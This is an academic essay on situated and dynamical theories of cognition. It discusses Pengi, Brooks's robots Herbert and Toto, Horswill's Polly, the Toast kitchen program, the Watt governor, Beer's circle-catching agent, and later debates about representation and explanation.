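Agre and Chapman's *Pengi* (1987) implements these ideas in a program that plays a video game. The player controls a penguin in a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it. The penguin can kick a block, which slides and kills any bee it hits. The bees keep moving, so a detailed plan would soon be out of date.

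Pengi plays without an explicit model of the game. Brooks describes agents of this type as combinational circuits, whose outputs depend only on their current inputs, with a little extra circuitry for timing. This makes Pengi almost a reactive mechanism.

*Situated Activity*, a set of course notes, shows how two simple rules can produce an organised routine. The rules are to run away when chased and to kick through any wall you run into. A penguin that follows both will alternately run and kick for as long as a bee chases it and walls block its way. A programmer could write this routine as a loop, but neither rule includes any repetition.

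Pengi also uses what Agre calls deictic representation, after the linguists' term for words such as "this" and "here", which pick out different things depending on who uses them and where. A conventional program might give each object a name and record that BLOCK-213 is at a certain position with BEE-23 next to it. Pengi instead has a term for the-bee-that-is-chasing-me-now. If one bee stops chasing and another starts, the same term applies to the new bee and triggers the same response, so Pengi doesn't need to keep track of which bee is which.

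This reduces the number of facts the program has to consider. With ten bees and a hundred blocks, there are a thousand possible facts of the form "this bee is next to this block". Pengi may need to check only whether the bee chasing it is next to the block it could kick.

The computer scientist Matthew Ginsberg had criticised systems that specify in advance what to do in every possible situation, and he extended the criticism to Pengi. Such a system can become impossibly large, since thirty independent yes-or-no facts give more than a billion situations. Chapman's *Penguins Can Make Cake* defends Pengi and argues that activity does not require plans. Deictic representation helps his case by keeping the number of facts small, although the system must still work out which bee is chasing the penguin.

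Deictic representations are still representations, since they are inner states that stand in for things and guide action. Vera and Simon later argued that they are also ordinary symbols. Agre claims only that keeping track of which individual object is which seldom helps an agent and usually gets in its way. That is plausible for bees and blocks, but a father collecting his daughter from school needs that particular child, not whichever one is by the gate. Agre allows that agents may also use other forms of representation, such as language, which can pick out individuals.

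### Brooks's layered robots

*Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) replaces the sense-model-plan-act framework with the subsumption architecture, in which parallel layers each produce a whole activity and connect directly to the world through sensing and acting. The first layer of Brooks's first such robot, Allen, used sonar to keep it away from people and furniture. A second layer chose a destination and steered the robot towards it, while the first avoided obstacles.

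Brooks concluded from such robots that, for simple kinds of intelligence, explicit models of the world get in the way and it is better to use the world as its own model. Agre had written much the same in his 1988 thesis. Brooks also proposed a more radical hypothesis, that representation is the wrong unit for building the bulk of an intelligent system. His robots are fair evidence for the first claim, but the second also covers systems far more capable than any he had built.

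The robot Herbert took the conclusion furthest. It collected drink cans from offices and brought them back to its starting point. Its designers decided that it should keep no information for longer than three seconds and that the parts producing its behaviour should not communicate internally. When the part that looked for cans found one, it drove the robot until the arm was lined up with the can. The part controlling the arm monitored the wheels and began to reach when they stopped turning, so it needed no signal from the part that had found the can. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers.

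As a result, if a person put a can in Herbert's hand, the arm would retract just as if the robot had found the can itself. Herbert's rules for doorways, such as turning left after going through one southbound, also depended on how far apart its fingers were. With an empty hand it followed the rules that led outward, and with a can it followed the rules that led home.

Brooks reports that Herbert picked up cans more than 100 times and navigated reliably for many hours. But it performed the whole task in only one final demonstration, partly because its chips worked loose after about 15 minutes on average. There is therefore good evidence that Herbert had the separate skills, but little that it could combine them. Herbert also relied on doorway rules that its designers had carefully worked out, so it carried some information about how to get home even though it had no map.

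In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks says that he had rejected explicit representations of goals and the representation schemes of traditional artificial intelligence, but had allowed partial models of the world suited to particular tasks. Many readers took him to be rejecting all representation, a criticism he calls invalid.

His example is Toto, a robot by Maja Matarić that built a map as it followed walls and furniture. Toto assigned each landmark it found to a small piece of its control network and linked the pieces for neighbouring landmarks. To send Toto to a landmark, a higher layer activated the piece for that landmark. The activation spread along the links to the piece for Toto's current position, where it indicated the direction of the shortest route.

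Toto used its map to predict what it would sense next, so the map is a world model, even though no central program reads it. Brooks can therefore accommodate robots with maps only by making his view less radical. The remaining dispute is largely about how an agent stores and uses its models, and how often it needs them. Brooks still expected his approach to cover human intelligence eventually, though he called this an empirical question. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh doubted that it would.

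### Horswill's method

A designer who follows the advice to use the world as its own model still needs to know which features of the world to rely on, and what each one is good for. Horswill gives a method for finding this out in *Analysis of Adaptation and Environment*. He starts with a general mechanism that needs a lot of computation and turns it step by step into the specialised one he wants to understand. At each step he replaces part of the mechanism with a substitute that needs less computation, and states the condition on the environment that makes the replacement safe.

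Horswill calls the set of environments in which an agent works its habitat. Two mechanisms are conditionally equivalent, given some constraint, if they behave in the same way, as far as the task is concerned, in every environment that satisfies the constraint. Suppose that a general mechanism *g* is equivalent to *s*₁ given constraint *C*₁, that *s*₁ is equivalent to *s*₂ given *C*₂, and so on until the last step, with constraint *C*ₙ, arrives at the specialised mechanism *s*. Then:

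habitat of *s* ⊇ habitat of *g* ∩ *C*₁ ∩ *C*₂ ∩ … ∩ *C*ₙ

So *s* works at least wherever *g* works and all the constraints hold. It may also work elsewhere, because a constraint may be stricter than necessary or *g* may fail for reasons that don't affect *s*.

The method is useful mainly because it links each constraint to the simplification it allows. If the agent moves to an environment where one constraint fails, the designer knows which part to replace and can keep the rest.

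### How Polly found its way round the laboratory

Horswill applied the method to Polly, a robot he had built. His paper *Polly* describes how the robot roamed the seventh floor of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory and offered visitors a tour. It asked them to wave a foot to accept, because its camera could see only their legs and feet. The robot processed images of just 64 by 48 pixels, 15 times a second, and a copy would have cost less than $10,000.

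To avoid obstacles, the robot has to turn towards the side with more free floor. A general method is to match features between the images from two cameras, calculate each feature's distance from its shift between the images, and work out which parts of the floor are occupied. The matching takes a lot of computation. It also fails on a plain carpet, which has no features to match, so the program has to assume that the floor continues flat wherever it finds none. That assumption would let the robot drive off a smooth cliff. Even the general method therefore relies on the environment, which its designers may not have noticed.

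Horswill derives Polly's method in three steps. The first concerns the task rather than the environment. The robot only has to compare the two sides, so it does not need distances in metres and can use any measure that always increases with distance.

The second step uses the flat floor. For a level camera at height *h* with focal length *f*, a point on the floor at distance *d* appears in the image at

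*f* × *h* / *d*

below the horizon. Suppose the camera is 0.5 m above the floor and the focal length is 1 unit. A point 1 m away then appears 0.5 units below the horizon, a point 2 m away 0.25 units below, and a point 4 m away 0.125 units below. Farther points are always higher in the image, and Horswill proves that this also holds for a camera tilted downwards, like Polly's. As long as obstacles rest on the floor, the robot can use height in the image in place of distance.

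The third step uses the plain carpet. Distinguishing floor from obstacles is very hard in general, but an edge detector is enough if the floor has no visible texture and the obstacles do. The program scans each column of the image from the bottom up until it meets an edge. The height it reaches shows how much free floor lies in that direction, and the robot turns to the side where these heights are greatest.

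Horswill's proof allows the carpet to have a pattern, provided that the pattern is fine enough and every obstacle has some coarser markings. Moving away from a surface or looking at it from an angle only makes its pattern appear finer. If the lighting is even and no surface is closer than a known distance, a detector tuned to coarse markings will therefore respond to the obstacles but not to the carpet.

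Horswill treats route-finding in the same way. A general planner would search through every position and heading the robot could have. Since the building is a network of corridors, the planner needs to search only the intersections. These form a grid, so the robot doesn't need to search at all. It can go north whenever its goal is to the north and a corridor leads that way. It still has to remember which direction it has chosen while it is between intersections, but Horswill writes that "Polly stores its state in its motor." Soon after choosing north, the robot is facing north, so its heading records the choice.

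Each of these savings depends on a feature of the building or of the robot's situation in it:

| Constraint | What it allows | What happens when it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The floor is flat and obstacles rest on it | Height in the image replaces distance | An overhanging tabletop looks farther away than it is |
| The carpet is plain and evenly lit | Any edge counts as an obstacle | Polly brakes for strong shadows, reflections on a shiny floor and borders between carpets |
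| Walls and obstacles stand out from the floor | A simple edge detector is enough | Polly has trouble with faint wall edges and in dim light |
| The robot sees each landmark from only a few directions | Simple matching identifies places | Polly misses places after going round an obstacle or in wide, cluttered corridors |
| Landmarks keep the same appearance | Stored images identify places | Polly cannot recognise the kitchen from one side after somebody moves the water bottles |
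| The corridors form a grid | The robot heads towards its goal without planning | It can get stuck where the only route leads away from the goal |

Horswill observed the failures of vision and place recognition, while the tabletop and missing-grid cases follow from the analysis. With the camera 0.5 m up, the edge of a table 0.25 m high and 1 m away appears at the same height in the image as floor 2 m away, so the robot would estimate that it had twice as much room as it did.

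Polly's failures are good evidence that Horswill identified what the robot relied on. It avoided obstacles well on most floors of the building, but on the shiny ninth floor it braked for reflections of the ceiling lights. He could handle the borders between carpets by adding a routine that recognised them, without changing the rest of the vision system. However, he says that he mainly used the method to analyse mechanisms after building them, and that his first guess at a mechanism seldom worked reliably.

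The method itself does not favour simple machinery. Horswill leaves open when a designer should specialise, and points out that a robot in a building with a more complicated layout could combine a planner with Polly's way of following corridors. Polly also could not have given tours without the information about landmarks and their positions that Horswill had given it in advance, though this took up only about a kilobyte.

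### Toast and the well-kept kitchen

The carpet stayed plain without any help from Polly. Other environments remain easy to use only because the agents in them keep them in order. In *Lifeworld Analysis*, Agre and Horswill extend the method to these cases. They define a lifeworld as an environment described in terms of the customary activities that go on there. A cat and a person can share a kitchen but live in different lifeworlds, because the space under a chair matters to them in different ways.

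One of their examples is a hospital, where staff cannot see whether an object is sterile. They follow conventions about where things go instead of testing everything. A tongue depressor in a paper wrapper counts as clean and one in the bin as dirty, so a nurse can tell them apart by looking.

Agre and Horswill's program Toast uses similar conventions to cook breakfasts in a simulated kitchen. It divides most objects into materials and tools. A material, such as an egg, goes through a fixed series of states (unbroken, broken, beaten, cooked), and in each state only one action advances it to the next. A tool, such as a whisk, gets dirty, but the cook can always wash it without affecting anything else.

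The program can therefore be very simple. At each step it chooses a material that it has already started to cook and looks up the next action in a table. If the tools for that action are clean, it goes ahead, and otherwise it cleans one of them. In one run it made an omelette, two pancakes and a slice of toast, and also set the table. It started the toast while the butter for the omelette was melting, and began setting the table while the bread was toasting. It could do this without a stored plan or an internal record of its progress because the next action depends on the current state of the material, so a beaten egg needs heating regardless of how it came to be beaten.

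Toast has to keep track of which egg it is cooking, because a cook who picks any uncooked egg at each step might keep starting new eggs without finishing one. Toast could remember its choice, but it would need more memory for every extra dish. In one version, the program instead treats any egg that is no longer whole as already started. In another, it treats eggs as in progress if they are on the counter or in the pan, but not if they are in the refrigerator.

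With two work areas, the cook can alternate between them, continuing with whatever is in front of it. Agre and Horswill prove that the cook will finish both dishes this way, as long as it keeps returning to each area and the two tasks share no objects.

Toast depends on these conventions just as Polly depends on its carpet. If somebody left a spare egg on the counter, the program could not tell it from an egg it had put there itself, and might cook it. Herbert would take a can from a stranger for the same reason, but in its case this was an advantage.

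Agre and Horswill do not claim that people can live entirely by reacting to their surroundings. They admit that people often depart from custom, for instance by prising off a lid with a spoon handle, and that the analysis does not yet cover such cases.

Another weakness is that the kitchen is simulated. Brooks insisted on physical robots because he thought simulations could lead researchers to overlook serious problems, especially in perception. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, argues that real software environments such as operating systems and databases are also suitable for research on agents. That defence does not help Toast much, because an agent in an operating system has to cope with something that other people built for their own purposes, whereas Agre and Horswill designed both the cook and the kitchen. Toast shows that a well-ordered kitchen could greatly reduce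 what a cook has to remember, but it does not show how far real kitchens do this.

### What the position has to claim

The interactionists rely on the explanation claim, which says that nobody can explain why a mechanism succeeds without describing its environment. Polly's program does not mention that the floor is flat, so a reader could not learn from the program alone why it works. The interactionists also need a more demanding version of the claim than the ship's chronometer requires, because an explanation of Polly or Toast has to list particular features of the surroundings and match each one to machinery that the agent can do without.

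The interactionist position also depends on the empirical claim that helpful environments are common enough for simple machinery to handle most of what agents do. Horswill's method cannot establish this, because it shows only what follows if the constraints hold. Agre's view that everyday life is almost wholly routine would support it, but nobody in the group measured how much of life is routine. This claim is the weakest part of the position, and a critic can challenge it while accepting everything Horswill proved about Polly.

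The interactionist position does not need the claim that intelligence belongs to the agent and environment together. The robot Herbert would collect cans just as well if its intelligence were attributed to the robot alone. Brooks does write that the dynamics of interaction with the world determine intelligence, and that it hardly matters where intelligence ends and environmental interaction begins. But he also says that intelligence is "in the eye of the observer", which is hard to reconcile with its being a property of the agent and environment together.

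The interactionists also do not need the constitution claim, that parts of the environment are literally parts of the mind. Agre and Horswill can explain how Toast keeps track of its eggs without deciding whether the refrigerator is part of the cook's mind. Agre does want theories with structures that cross the boundary of the head, and he and Horswill write that an agent's customary surroundings are *almost* like an extension of its mind.

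## The dynamical position: agent and environment as one system

Horswill could list the features Polly relied on because the carpet and the corridors stayed the same while the robot moved. Often, though, an agent's actions change its surroundings, which changes what the agent senses next. The cognitive scientist Randall Beer and the philosophers Tim van Gelder and Anthony Chemero think that behaviour generally works this way. They conclude that one set of equations should describe both the agent and its environment, and that these equations leave little or no role for representations in explaining behaviour. In *Information and Dynamics in Brain-Body-Environment Systems*, Beer argues that the proper unit of analysis is the entire brain-body-environment system, not just the brain.

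The vocabulary comes from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of change over time. A system's state is the current value of everything about it that changes. For a child's swing, the state is the angle of the ropes and the speed of the seat. A parameter, such as the length of the ropes, stays fixed but affects how the state changes. An attractor is a state, or a repeating cycle of states, that the system approaches from anywhere nearby. If nobody pushes the swing, its attractor is hanging still. A small change to a parameter usually only shifts an attractor, but at certain values it can make an attractor appear, vanish or split in two, which mathematicians call a bifurcation.

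In *The dynamics of perception and action*, William Warren applies the terms "attractor" and "bifurcation" to people doing tasks such as braking a vehicle and bouncing a ball on a racquet. An attractor corresponds to a stable way of doing the task, and a bifurcation to a switch from one behaviour to another.

### Two equations

Beer (1995), in *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*, models the agent and the environment as two coupled systems. If *x*ₐ is the state of the agent and *x*ₑ the state of the environment, then

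d*x*ₐ/d*t* = *A*(*x*ₐ; *S*(*x*ₑ); *u*ₐ)

d*x*ₑ/d*t* = *E*(*x*ₑ; *M*(*x*ₐ); *u*ₑ)

The left side of each equation is a rate of change, and *A* and *E* are the rules that determine it. The sensing function *S* turns the environment's state into input for the agent, and the acting function *M* turns the agent's state into effects on the environment. The remaining parameters, *u*ₐ and *u*ₑ, include the strength of the agent's internal connections and the slope of the ground. Sensory input therefore works as a parameter of the agent that the environment keeps changing, partly in response to the agent.

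A small example shows why neither equation is enough by itself. Suppose that one number, *a*, describes the agent and one number, *e*, describes the environment, and that

d*a*/d*t* = −*a* + 2*e*

d*e*/d*t* = −*e* + 2*a*

If we hold *e* at 1, *a* settles at 2. If we hold *a* at 1, *e* settles at 2. But if both start at 1 and are free to change, they grow without limit, doubling about every 0.7 units of time, much as a microphone howls when it is too close to its loudspeaker. If the environment instead reacts in the opposite direction, so that d*e*/d*t* = −*e* − 2*a*, both values swing back and forth by smaller and smaller amounts towards zero. The agent's equation is the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from it alone which will happen.

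Neither half can swing alone, either. With a fixed input, a system described by one number has only one rate of change at each value, so it cannot rise through a value and later fall back through it. In *The Dynamically Extended Mind* (2013), Tom Froese and colleagues report a similar result for two simulated agents that interact through sound. When coupled, the agents' neural networks behave in ways that are mathematically impossible for the same networks in isolation. Froese and colleagues use this result to defend the extended mind thesis against the charge that it confuses influence with constitution.

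The result is sound, but it doesn't make the parts dispensable. We can calculate what the pair will do from both equations, but not from one alone. This strongly supports the claim about explanation, but it doesn't show that the environment is part of the agent's mind. Someone interested mainly in inner machinery can still ask what the agent's equation contributes.

Beer also uses the coupled equations to define adaptive fit. An agent fits its environment if their joint trajectory satisfies a given constraint. For an animal, the constraint might be that its energy reserves never run out, and for a robot, that it keeps moving forward. In the small example, suppose *a* must stay between −3 and 3. The agent meets this constraint in the environment that reacts in the opposite direction but soon breaks it in the other environment. The same agent is therefore fit in one environment and unfit in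 the other.

This definition explains much of the group's suspicion of representations. Under it, an agent's success depends on what happens over time, not on whether anything inside the agent is accurate. But someone still has to supply the constraint, because the equations alone do not determine which trajectories count as success.

### The steam-engine governor

Van Gelder's main example, from a 1995 essay, is a device for keeping a steam engine at a constant speed. The engine tends to speed up when the steam pressure rises or when workers disconnect some of the machines it drives. Van Gelder first imagines a programmer's solution, a device that would measure the engine's speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate how far to adjust the throttle valve, make the adjustment and start again.

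James Watt's governor works without any such calculation. The engine turns an upright spindle that has two weighted arms hinged to it. When the engine speeds up, the spindle turns faster and the arms swing up and out. A linkage from the arms then partly closes the throttle valve, so less steam reaches the engine and it slows down. As it slows, the arms drop and the valve opens again.

If *θ* is the angle between the arms and the spindle, the arms move according to

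d²*θ*/d*t*² = (*nω*)² cos *θ* sin *θ* − (*g*/*l*) sin *θ* − *r* (d*θ*/d*t*)

Here *ω* is the engine's speed, *n* is the gearing between engine and spindle, *l* is the length of the arms, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *r* measures friction in the hinges. The first term drives the arms outwards, the second pulls them down and the third damps their movement. Arms that have stopped moving at an angle must have the first two terms in balance, so

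cos *θ* = *g* / (*l* × (*nω*)²)

A spindle turning at 5 radians per second holds arms half a metre long at about 38 degrees. The angle increases to 57 degrees at 6 radians per second and 66 degrees at 7. Below about 4.4 radians per second, the arms hang straight down. A bifurcation occurs as the spindle passes that speed, when hanging down stops being an attractor and a raised position becomes one.

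A second equation describes how the engine's speed depends on the throttle, and therefore on the angle of the arms. Each equation contains a quantity whose change the other describes, as in Beer's scheme. Van Gelder argues that the two equations explain the governor completely without mentioning representations. He also points out that the arms, the valve and the engine affect one another continuously, so the governor does not measure first and act afterwards.

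The philosopher William Bechtel objected in 1998 that the governor does contain a representation, since the angle of its arms represents the engine's speed. The valve needs to open or close according to the speed, and the arms convey the speed in a form that can move the valve, which seems to be why Watt put them there.

Van Gelder had already considered the possibility that the arm angle represents the speed. He replies, in part, that the angle matches the speed only once the arms have settled. If the spindle jumps from 6 to 7 radians per second, the arms are at first still near 57 degrees and rising towards 66, so the angle is briefly wrong. But a thermometer carried indoors from the cold is also briefly wrong, and people still say that it represents the temperature. He also argues that "standing for" is too simple a relation to capture how the arms and the engine control each other. This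 argument is more interesting, but a driver who watches the speedometer also changes the speed it shows, and the needle still represents the speed.

Tonneau thinks van Gelder and Bechtel most likely disagreed because they had different conceptions of representation. That seems right. The governor's arms qualify if a representation is any inner state that carries information to another part that uses it, but not if it has to guide action when the thing it stands for is absent, because the arms drop as soon as the engine stops turning the spindle.

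The governor provides little evidence for or against representations in minds. Van Gelder never claimed that it was a cognitive system, and it only has to regulate an engine to which it is permanently attached. Even if it has no representations, that shows only that some regulation is possible without them.

### An agent that catches circles

Beer wanted an example closer to cognition that was still simple enough to analyse completely. He simulated an agent that moves left and right along a floor while an object falls towards it. The agent has to catch the object if it is a circle and avoid it if it is a diamond.

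The agent has seven sensors, which measure the distance to the object along rays that fan out from its body. Its controller is a network of 14 simulated neurons: one for each sensor, five in the middle that all connect to one another, and two that drive the agent's movement. Zednik (2011) sets out the model as 16 equations in *Nature of Dynamical Explanation*. Fourteen describe how the neurons' activity changes, one for each neuron. Another gives the agent's horizontal speed from the difference between the two motor neurons, and the last describes the object falling at a constant rate.

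Beer used an evolutionary search to set the network's connections, as Gauci and colleagues later did for the six numbers that control their clustering robots.

The successful agent repeatedly moves from side to side as the object falls, and only then settles underneath it or off to one side. It does not identify the object before it starts moving. Nobody had specified this active scanning or could have guessed it by looking at the equations, so Beer treated it as the main thing to explain.

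For each possible position of the object relative to the agent, he calculated the speed at which the agent would eventually move if the object stayed there. This gave him one map for circles and another for diamonds, each showing where the agent would move towards the object and where it would move away. He then drew the agent's actual paths on the maps.

Because the object keeps falling and the agent keeps moving, the agent often leaves a region before the region has had its full effect. It overshoots when it crosses a region quickly, and reverses when it stays long enough in one that pushes it the other way. Active scanning is a series of these overshoots and reversals, and it ends differently for circles and diamonds because their maps differ.

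Beer concluded that the network alone does not really "know" circles from diamonds, and that the distinction "arises over time through the interaction of these subsystems". He also looked inside the network and found that separate maps for four of the five middle neurons added up roughly to the whole map for circles, while the fifth seemed to play no significant part. But he found no neuron that detects either shape.

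In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, Andy Clark quotes Beer's conclusion and questions how far it extends. He imagines a person who reads a "Do not flush" sign on a broken toilet, understands it, flushes anyway, and knows at once that this was a mistake. Beer's agent cannot be in that position, because the only evidence of what it judges is what it does. Beer dated the decision to the point where the agent commits itself irreversibly, very late in the object's fall. Clark replies that people often make a firm decision and then change it.

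Clark suspects that an agent that really knows the difference between circles and diamonds will have inner states that code for it. Nobody can test this on a network in which the same few neurons both classify the shapes and steer the agent. His objection therefore leaves Beer's analysis intact but makes it risky to generalise from this agent to people.

De Pinedo and Noble, in *Mind/body problems?*, accept that the agent has no representations but doubt that equations are enough. From the equations alone, it would be very hard to see that the agent was catching circles and avoiding diamonds. They think we also need to describe what the agent does and knows, and they treat knowledge as a feature of the coupled system. The first point is convincing, but the second is the attribution claim, that intelligence belongs to agent and environment together, and it does not follow from the first. We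 may need to say that the agent catches circles even if we haven't settled where its knowledge is.

### Width instead of shape

Beer had described the task in an earlier paper and asked whether such an agent would contain circle detectors or use representations. In *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, Fitzpatrick took up the challenge by evolving his own agents to Beer's specification. With a population of 100, he produced a fully competent agent after several thousand generations.

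Beer had speculated that the agents would distinguish smooth objects from pointed ones, but every agent Fitzpatrick evolved for this task relied on width in some way. The circles were 30 units across, and the diamonds had sides of 30 units, so they measured about 42 units (30 × √2) from corner to corner. When Fitzpatrick widened a circle to 42 units, one of his agents fled from it, and when he shrank a diamond to 30 units, the agent caught it. When he made the circles and diamonds equally wide, the best agent he could evolve was unreliable. He thought Beer's agent probably used width too, though he couldn't be certain.

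Width works as a substitute for shape only because the circles in this environment happen to be narrower. Horswill found the same kind of dependence in Polly, which could treat any edge as an obstacle because the carpet was plain. In Beer's case, the dependence nearly went unnoticed, even though he had written the whole environment himself.

Fitzpatrick then worked out how the agent measured width. He let one sensor at a time respond as if the object had the other shape, and found that only two of the seven mattered much. As the agent approached a circle, one of these sensors stopped responding before the other started, whereas their responses overlapped with a diamond. By artificially changing the length of the gap between the two responses, he could make the agent do anything from catching the object to fleeing from it.

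He also nudged the activity of each middle neuron at different moments. For three of them, this hardly affected the outcome. Nudging either of the other two could reverse it, but only between roughly steps 50 and 100 of a run of about 300.

During that period, the state of those two neurons is related to the object's shape and determines what the agent does, so it could arguably be called a representation. Fitzpatrick decides against this because the period is brief, its timing depends on how far away the object is, and a different pair of neurons plays the same role when the object is on the other side. He prefers to call it a bifurcation.

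His reasons are not conclusive. He built the network with identical left and right halves, so the matching neurons were bound to take over when the object changed sides. A car's indicator also flashes only briefly, on one side or the other, and still represents which way the driver means to turn. Calling the event a bifurcation does not rule out its being a representation, since "bifurcation" describes how the state changes and "representation" describes what the state is for.

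Another of Fitzpatrick's findings gives the dynamical position more support. When he changed the object's shape late in the fall, the agent carried on as before. The large differences inside the network appeared only late, and he found that they resulted from how near the agent was to the object. The agent may therefore keep its decision partly in its position rather than entirely inside the network, much as Polly kept its choice of direction in its heading.

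### Information and attractors

In 2015 Beer and Paul Williams analysed agents with a harder task. Each agent watched one object fall, then had to catch or avoid a second object depending on which of the two was larger. To succeed, the agent had to retain something about the first object's size after that object was gone.

Beer and Williams described the same agents in informational and dynamical terms. For the informational description, they measured how much a neuron's activity reduces uncertainty about an object's size, to trace where information about the first object went and which neurons still held it when the second appeared. For the dynamical description, they followed the network's state as the second object fell. At first the state moved toward a single attractor regardless of the objects' sizes. Then a bifurcation produced two attractors, one leading to a catch and the other to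 avoidance.

The two descriptions fit together. One neuron gave the most information about relative size when the trajectories for catching and avoiding were furthest apart. But neither description summarizes the other, because a trajectory belongs to a single trial, while the information in a neuron depends on how its activity varies across many trials with objects of different sizes.

In a talk with the same title as the paper on the unit of analysis, Beer calls information theory and dynamical systems theory two mathematical lenses and says we should not ask which is right. This position is much milder than the claim that representation is a misleading idea. It also fits his results better, because a neuron that stores an object's size after the object has vanished is a much stronger candidate for a representation than the arms of a governor.

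An experiment by Phattanasri, Hillel Chiel and Beer in 2007 weakens van Gelder's argument from continuity. They evolved agents to learn which of two smells went with edible food, and kept reversing the pairing without warning. Some successful agents had only three middle neurons, and their activity changed smoothly. Yet the researchers could summarise the normal operation of one such agent as a machine that moves between a few separate states as smells and rewards arrive. A system with smooth equations can therefore still work in distinct steps, and we have to examine the particular system to find out whether it does.

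### Chemero's argument

Chemero defends the most thorough version of the position in his 2009 book *Radical Embodied Cognitive Science*. He distinguishes the claim that brains contain no representations from the claim that our best explanations of behaviour do not need them, and he relies mainly on the second. He can therefore accept Bechtel's claim that the governor's arms are a representation, while arguing that the label adds nothing because someone who has the equations can already predict everything the governor will do.

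He adds that when an agent and its environment strongly affect each other, we treat them as two things for convenience, and the real object of study is the single system they form. Wilson and Golonka, whose account of the outfielder relies on control without prediction, likewise think that if cognition spans brain, body and environment, explaining it will not require the inner states of traditional cognitive science.

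The argument that representations add nothing depends on having the complete equations. Beer had them because he wrote them, but nobody has them for a person crossing a road. A researcher who must first find the equations may learn a lot by asking what a neuron carries information about. The argument would also make the phrase "catches circles" redundant as a description of Beer's agent, yet de Pinedo and Noble are surely right that we would understand the agent less without it.

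Chemero recognises that researchers need guidance on which equations to try, and he takes it from the ecological psychology of James Gibson, who studied the information available to a moving observer in light and sound. Chapman's strategy for catching fly balls shows how this can work, since the fielder controls a quantity found in the changing view of the ball. It is less clear what would play the same role for someone planning next year's holiday.

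The single-system argument has a different weakness. Zednik notes that Beer's 16 equations are mathematically equivalent to two coupled systems, one of 14 equations and one of two. Both descriptions are mathematically valid, and there is no mathematical reason to treat either as the true one. The two-system description also doesn't divide agent from environment in the obvious place, because it includes the agent's own position in the environment's two equations.

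### Describing and explaining

Critics also complain that dynamical models only describe behaviour rather than explain it. In 2011, the philosophers of neuroscience David Kaplan and Carl Craver argued that a model explains something only if its variables correspond to parts or activities of the mechanism responsible, and the links between the variables correspond to causes. A model can predict accurately without meeting this standard, as a falling barometer predicts a storm without explaining it.

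A common test case is the movement of two index fingers. People can wag them slowly either in step or in alternation. If they start in alternation and speed up, at some point their fingers slip into step. The psychologist Scott Kelso and colleagues describe this with a single quantity, *φ*, which measures how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle:

d*φ*/d*t* = −*a* sin *φ* − 2*b* sin 2*φ*

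When the fingers are in step, *φ* is zero, and a small deviation *δ* changes at the rate −(*a* + 4*b*)*δ*, so it always shrinks. When they alternate, *φ* is 180 degrees and the rate is (*a* − 4*b*)*δ*, so the deviation shrinks only if *b*/*a* is greater than 1/4. In the model, this ratio falls as the fingers speed up, and alternation stops being an attractor when it reaches 1/4.

The model predicts when the switch should happen, but *a* and *b* do not stand for any particular nerve or muscle. Zednik adds that the model cannot be used to identify which other things will behave the same way. It applies to anything that acts as a pair of coupled oscillators, and we have to look at how a thing works to learn whether it does.

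Chemero and his allies reply that explanation does not always require a mechanism. A law can also explain if it covers many cases and shows what would happen under different conditions. Stepp, Chemero and the psychologist Michael Turvey (2011) defend a pluralism in which computational, connectionist and dynamical approaches can all contribute. The appeal to laws is reasonable for the finger model, which shows what will happen if the person speeds up. Still, most people who ask why the fingers fall into step will also want to know what in the body makes *b*/*a* decrease.

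Zednik replies that some dynamical models do describe mechanisms. One, by Esther Thelen and colleagues, models a mistake that infants make. After finding a toy several times in one place, infants under a year old often keep reaching there even when they have just watched someone hide it elsewhere. In the model, every location has a level of activation, and the infant reaches for the first location to pass a threshold. The layout of the task, the latest hiding, and a memory trace of earlier reaches all raise the activation. Zednik treats these three inputs as working parts of a mechanism, although the model does not yet map them to locations in the brain.

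His other example is Beer's agent, whose two main parts are the embodied brain and the environment. Each part affects the other in a definite way, and the maps show how the two together produce the scanning. Beer himself wrote, "We will decompose the agent-environment dynamics," before doing so.

This is a good answer to Kaplan and Craver, but it creates a problem for Chemero. Beer's analysis explains the scanning because it divides the system into brain and environment, and then the brain into neurons. The more successful the analysis is, the harder it is to claim that agent and environment form an indivisible whole. Zednik's version keeps the environment in the explanation but accepts that the parts have separate roles.

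Researchers also have yet to show that an explanation of a simulated agent applies to any animal. Brancazio and Meyer (2023), in *Minimal model explanations of cognition*, argue that such models can reveal mistakes about what a behaviour requires. If a simulated agent with 14 neurons can sort objects without circle detectors, then sorting objects is not in itself evidence of them. This is a useful warning against inferring inner machinery from behaviour, but it doesn't show what a cat or a child uses.

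### Equations that change, and agents that move

Beer has since become more cautious about the general thesis, arguing in *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science* that the concept of a dynamical system is not enough by itself to make a scientific theory. Almost anything that changes is a dynamical system, including a digital computer on many definitions, so calling minds dynamical systems is not very informative. The informative part of a model is which variables it uses and how they affect each other.

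Even a well-chosen pair of equations may not be enough to describe a living thing. In *Laying down a forking path*, Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer defend enactivism, which holds that organisms make sense of the world through their own activity. They argue that organisms alter how they are coupled to the environment, so that over a lifetime the variables and even the laws of the system can change. A child who learns to read, for example, can be affected by marks on paper in new ways. Beer's 1995 equations can represent a change in *x*ₐ or *u*ₐ, but they take the rules *A*, *S* and *M* as given.

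The mathematics also has a gap that matters to the central idea. Weinstein (2025), in *G-systems and 4E Cognitive Science*, observes that researchers have so far used dynamical concepts mostly as heuristics, without a rigorous theory behind them. In the standard model, *f* determines how the external state *x* changes, *h* turns *x* into a sensor reading, *φ* updates the agent's internal state *ι*, and *π* is the policy that selects an action. At each step,

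*x*′ = *f*(*x*, *π*(*ι*))

*ι*′ = *φ*(*ι*, *h*(*x*′))

Because *x* describes the agent's body in its surroundings, it already mixes the body with the world. If the agent gains a joint or moves to another room, the modeller has to write new functions from scratch. Yet a camera responds to light in the same way in every room. A theory in which fit depends on both agent and environment should let us put one agent into two environments and compare them.

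Weinstein's remedy is to describe agent and environment separately and let them share some variables. If the agent is a ball among other balls, for instance, its own push and the pushes it receives add up. A modeller can then change the other balls, or even the physics, without rewriting the agent.

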